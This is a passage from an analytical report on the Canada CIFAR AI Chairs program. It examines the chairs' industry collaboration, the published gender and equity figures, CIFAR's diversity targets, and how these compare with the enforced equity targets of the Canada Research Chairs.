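About half of the chairs who responded (48%) had collaborated with private companies, and two-thirds of those said the work led to new or improved products, processes or services. Respondents also reported 18 spin-off companies. These are the chairs' own accounts, and ISED did not report how successful the products or companies were.

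Only 17% of survey respondents reported environmental uses, although CIFAR had made climate change one of its three main themes in 2021. Some of that research may need more time before it is put to use. The survey came before the May 2026 appointments, so it doesn't show whether Alberta's interdisciplinary hiring has changed the pattern.

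## What is known about gender and diversity among the chairs

Women made up about a fifth of the chairs in 2019–20, the last year with a published figure. CIFAR set a minimum of 25% in 2023 but does not appear to have published the share of women since, so it is unclear whether the program meets that minimum.

Only four published figures describe gender or diversity across the whole program. *CIFAR names first cohort of Artificial Intelligence Chairs* (Simpson, December 2018) reported nine women among the first 29 chairs. Davidson also reported nine women four months later, when the program had 46 chairs. The other two figures come from the federal evaluations.

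| Date | Figure | Chairs at the time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | 9 women (31%) | 29 | Simpson |
| April 2019 | 9 women (20%) | 46 | Davidson |
| 2019–20 | 19% female, 68% male, 1% preferred not to say, 13% not stated | 80 | ISED |
| 2023–24 | 61% in an equity-deserving group | 129 | ISED |

### Nine women in 2018 and nine in 2019

If the first two figures are both right, none of the 17 chairs added in April 2019 was a woman. That is unlikely, because if women made up 22% of the candidates, a random group of 17 would include no women only about 1.5% of the time. CIFAR may have repeated the December number without updating it.

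Davidson's announcement names only one of the 17, Graham Taylor. Even a full list would not establish their genders, because names are not reliable evidence of gender.

### The share of women in 2019–20

The percentages for 2019–20 fit a program of 80 chairs: 15 women, 54 men, one person who preferred not to say and ten with no gender stated. (They add up to 101% because of rounding.)

The 19% is a share of all 80 chairs, including the 11 whose gender is unknown. Among the 69 with a recorded gender, 22% were women. The true share is between 19%, if none of the 11 was a woman, and 33%, if all of them were. The best estimate is 22%, but it assumes that the share of women among the 11 was the same as among the other 69.

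In the same year, women were 29% of the researchers in CIFAR's other programs (100 of 343). In the group of programs that covers physics and computing, the nearest equivalent to the AI chairs within CIFAR, the share was 23%, close to that among the chairs.

The evaluators reported a commitment to update the data as new people joined, and said diversity data should be collected more consistently. But ISED's later evaluation lists "No data" on the chairs' diversity for 2021–22 and 2022–23.

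### Why 61% is not a rise from 19%

The last two rows of the table measure different things, so the difference between them isn't evidence of a large improvement. The 19% is the share who are women, while the 61% is the share who belong to any equity-deserving group, which ISED defines as a group whose members face discrimination and institutional barriers because of their identity. ISED doesn't list the groups, but the term usually covers women, racialized people, Indigenous people and people with disabilities.

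The 61% is therefore consistent with no change in the share of women. If women were still 22% of the chairs, and half of the other chairs belonged to another equity-deserving group, the total would be 61%. The figure also does not show a trend in overall diversity, because there is no earlier figure for equity-deserving groups to compare it with.

A single total also doesn't show differences between groups. For example, the program could have many racialized chairs and almost no Indigenous ones. In the 2022 evaluation's survey of researchers in CIFAR's other programs, 14% identified with a visible minority, 3% had a disability and 2% were Indigenous. No similar breakdown for the AI chairs seems to be public.

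The 61% probably comes from CIFAR's yearly self-identification survey, which asks about gender identity, sexual orientation, disability, religion, Indigeneity and race, among other things. People can answer "prefer not to say" to any question. ISED did not report how many chairs gave that answer or whether it counted them in the total.

### CIFAR's targets for the chairs

The program does have numerical targets. Elissa Strome announced them in CIFAR's *International Women’s Day 2023* (2023), on behalf of CIFAR and the three institutes:

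- at least 25% of all chairs should be women or non-binary
- at least 40% of new chairs recruited over the next five years should belong to equity-deserving groups
- at least 30% of the chairs' trainees should belong to those groups

Strome called these "minimum starting points", but gave no clear deadline for the 25% and mentioned no penalty for missing any of the three.

The targets for equity-deserving groups look easy to meet. If 61% of all chairs were in such a group in 2023–24, CIFAR could meet its 40% minimum for new recruits while the program became less diverse. The trainee target is also well below the actual level. Among graduates supervised by chairs in 2022–23 and 2023–24, the share in an equity-deserving group was 58% at Amii, 61% at Vector and 67% at Mila, according to ISED.

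The 25% target is more demanding. CIFAR's *AICan* (2023) counts 122 active chairs in March 2023, so meeting the target then would have required at least 31 women and non-binary people, about twice the 15 women recorded three years earlier. With the 143 chairs that Davidson reported in May 2026, it would require 36. To get from 15 to 36, women and non-binary people would have to make up a third of the program's net growth (21 of 63). The comparison is inexact because the 2019–20 data had no separate category for non-binary people.

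If Simpson's count is right, the first 29 chairs would have met the target, so it is not especially ambitious by the program's early standard.

Privacy is a weak reason for not publishing the current share. An outside company, Diversio, runs the survey and gives CIFAR only anonymous totals, and the share of women is one such total. CIFAR had also committed to reporting on its diversity efforts "internally and externally", according to its *AICan 2020* (2020). A low response rate might make CIFAR reluctant to publish, but it did not stop ISED from publishing the 61%.

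It is also unclear how much the targets still matter. CIFAR's *Equity, Diversity & Inclusion in AI* page, where one might expect to find them, contains a general commitment but no numbers.

### Other commitments by CIFAR and the institutes

CIFAR's board approved its first diversity action plan in April 2020. CIFAR's *Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion* lists the main aims, which include removing unconscious bias from decisions and giving underrepresented groups more opportunities. ISED's later evaluation names three measures: balanced membership on review committees, support for researchers who take parental leave, and scholarships for Black or Indigenous students.

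These measures affect different stages of a career. A balanced committee can make the review fairer, but it considers only the people the institutes nominate. Parental leave support could help existing chairs stay. Scholarships may widen the pool of candidates, but a student who receives one now will probably not be ready for a chair for many years. The evaluators counted the measures as progress without testing whether they had changed who became a chair.

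By 2022, the institutes had diversity strategies and committees to oversee them. They also offer bursaries, mentoring and training for underrepresented groups. One example is the AI4Good Lab, a seven-week program that teaches women and gender-diverse students to build machine learning projects. According to ISED's 2022 evaluation, 73% of participants said at the end of the lab that they were more interested in an AI career.

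All three institutes and CIFAR have also joined the 50-30 Challenge, a federal initiative that asks organizations to aim for 50% women and 30% members of equity-deserving groups in leadership roles. This commitment does not cover the chairs, so an institute could meet both goals without nominating any more women for them.

In the 2022 evaluation's survey, 77% of the chairs agreed that the AI strategy supported an equitable, diverse and inclusive group of researchers and trainees, while 65% of researchers in CIFAR's other programs agreed that CIFAR did. But women made up a smaller share of the chairs than of those researchers, so these opinions are not a good measure of actual diversity.

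### How the Canada Research Chairs enforce their targets

The Canada Research Chairs are a separate federal program for professors in all fields. It is much larger, with 2,285 positions at 76 universities in 2021, according to University Affairs' *Latest settlement in CRC equity issue sets hard deadline for targets*. Universities make the nominations, and they face much stricter rules than the AI institutes do:

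| | Canada CIFAR AI Chairs | Canada Research Chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Target for women | 25%, including non-binary people | 50.9% by December 2029, including gender minorities |
| Other targets | 40% of new recruits in equity-deserving groups | 22% racialized, 7.5% with disabilities, 4.9% Indigenous |
| Penalty | None announced | Limits on nominations, then fewer chairs |
| Published results | Program-wide figures for two years | Figures by university and group, with small numbers withheld |

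CIFAR and the institutes announced their own targets, while the Canada Research Chairs Program's stricter rules follow from human rights complaints. Eight academics complained in 2003 and reached a settlement in 2006, according to the program's *Equity, Diversity and Inclusion Requirements and Practices*. A 2019 addendum set out legally binding requirements (Government of Canada, 2023). After a complaint by the law professor Amir Attaran, a further settlement in 2021 provided that universities that miss the 2029 deadline would lose chairs.

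Universities also face interim deadlines in December 2022, 2025 and 2027. Under the Canada Research Chairs Program's *Institutional equity targets 2021 to 2029*, a university that misses one can make new nominations only from the designated groups in which it still has a gap. Universities with 40 or more chairs must set separate targets for senior and junior positions, so they cannot make up for a shortage of senior women by appointing junior ones. CIFAR's 25% is a single figure for the whole program, so one institute could fall well short while the others made up the difference.

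The Canada Research Chairs Program enforces its equity requirements. McGill and York can currently nominate only people from the four designated groups because they missed their December 2025 targets, according to the program's *Consequences of not meeting the program’s equity, diversity and inclusion requirements*. In January 2023, York had 11 chairs in the category for women and gender minorities, six short of its 2025 target. McGill had 81, above its target of 65, so its shortfall was probably in another group.

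None of this restricts nominations for the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, many of whom work at McGill.

### Whether the pool of candidates is too small

ISED's 2022 evaluation described the share of women among the chairs as consistent with the research literature. Interviewees said there were few candidates from equity-deserving groups and strong competition for them. University enrolment in mathematics, computing and information science doubled between 2008–09 and 2018–19, but women's share rose only from 27.0% to 27.8%.

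The share of women depends partly on the field. In 2019–20, women were 58% of the scholars in CIFAR's Global Scholars program for early-career researchers, which the evaluators said drew on many disciplines. The AI chairs come from a narrower range of subjects.

But the size of the pool does not fully explain why women hold only an estimated 22% of the chairs, which is below their share of enrolment. Enrolment is only a rough guide, since most students never become professors and the program also recruits abroad. CIFAR's summer school for early-career AI researchers is a closer comparison. Women made up 31% of its participants in 2019–20, although the organizers may have selected for gender balance.

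Women held 15 of the 80 chairs, only five short of 25%. Competition for candidates might have made it hard to find five more, but a shortage of women across the field does not by itself show that it was impossible.

The institutes also choose whom to nominate. Neither CIFAR nor ISED appears to have published the gender of nominees, so outsiders cannot tell whether the institutes nominated few women, the committee rejected more of them, or women turned down offers. Each would call for a different remedy. For example, training more students would do little if the institutes were overlooking qualified women.

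Experience with the Canada Research Chairs suggests that nominations can change much faster than the pool of candidates. Women held 30% of those chairs when the government threatened to withdraw funding, according to Chemistry World's *Canada’s research universities under pressure to diversify*. The science minister had given universities two years to meet their targets, and later told a parliamentary committee that they "really changed the way they do nominations". Half of the nominees were women for the first time, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

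The University of Waterloo is a more recent example. It had 19 Canada Research Chairs in the category for women and gender minorities in June 2021 and 38, or 58.5% of its total, by January 2026, according to its *CRC equity targets and data*.

Universities can move a Canada Research Chair from a field with few women to one with many, while the AI institutes have less room to do that. Comparing the two programs gives good reason to look at how the institutes choose nominees, but it doesn't show that a 50.9% target would be realistic in AI.

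Targets also have critics, some of whom object that they put diversity ahead of excellence, as University Affairs' *Canada Research Chairs program announces new, more ambitious equity targets* noted. The Macdonald-Laurier Institute, a think tank, returned to the subject in September 2026 with *The Equity-Excellence Trade-Off*. The Canada Research Chairs Program responds that every nominee must pass the same peer review. That protects a minimum standard, but a university might still reject a stronger candidate to meet a target.

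The AI institutes could also widen the pool by nominating people from more fields, as Amii did in May 2026 with its interdisciplinary appointments. If the evaluators were right about why the Global Scholars had so many women, those appointments should have raised the share of women among the chairs, but CIFAR's announcement did not include a gender breakdown.
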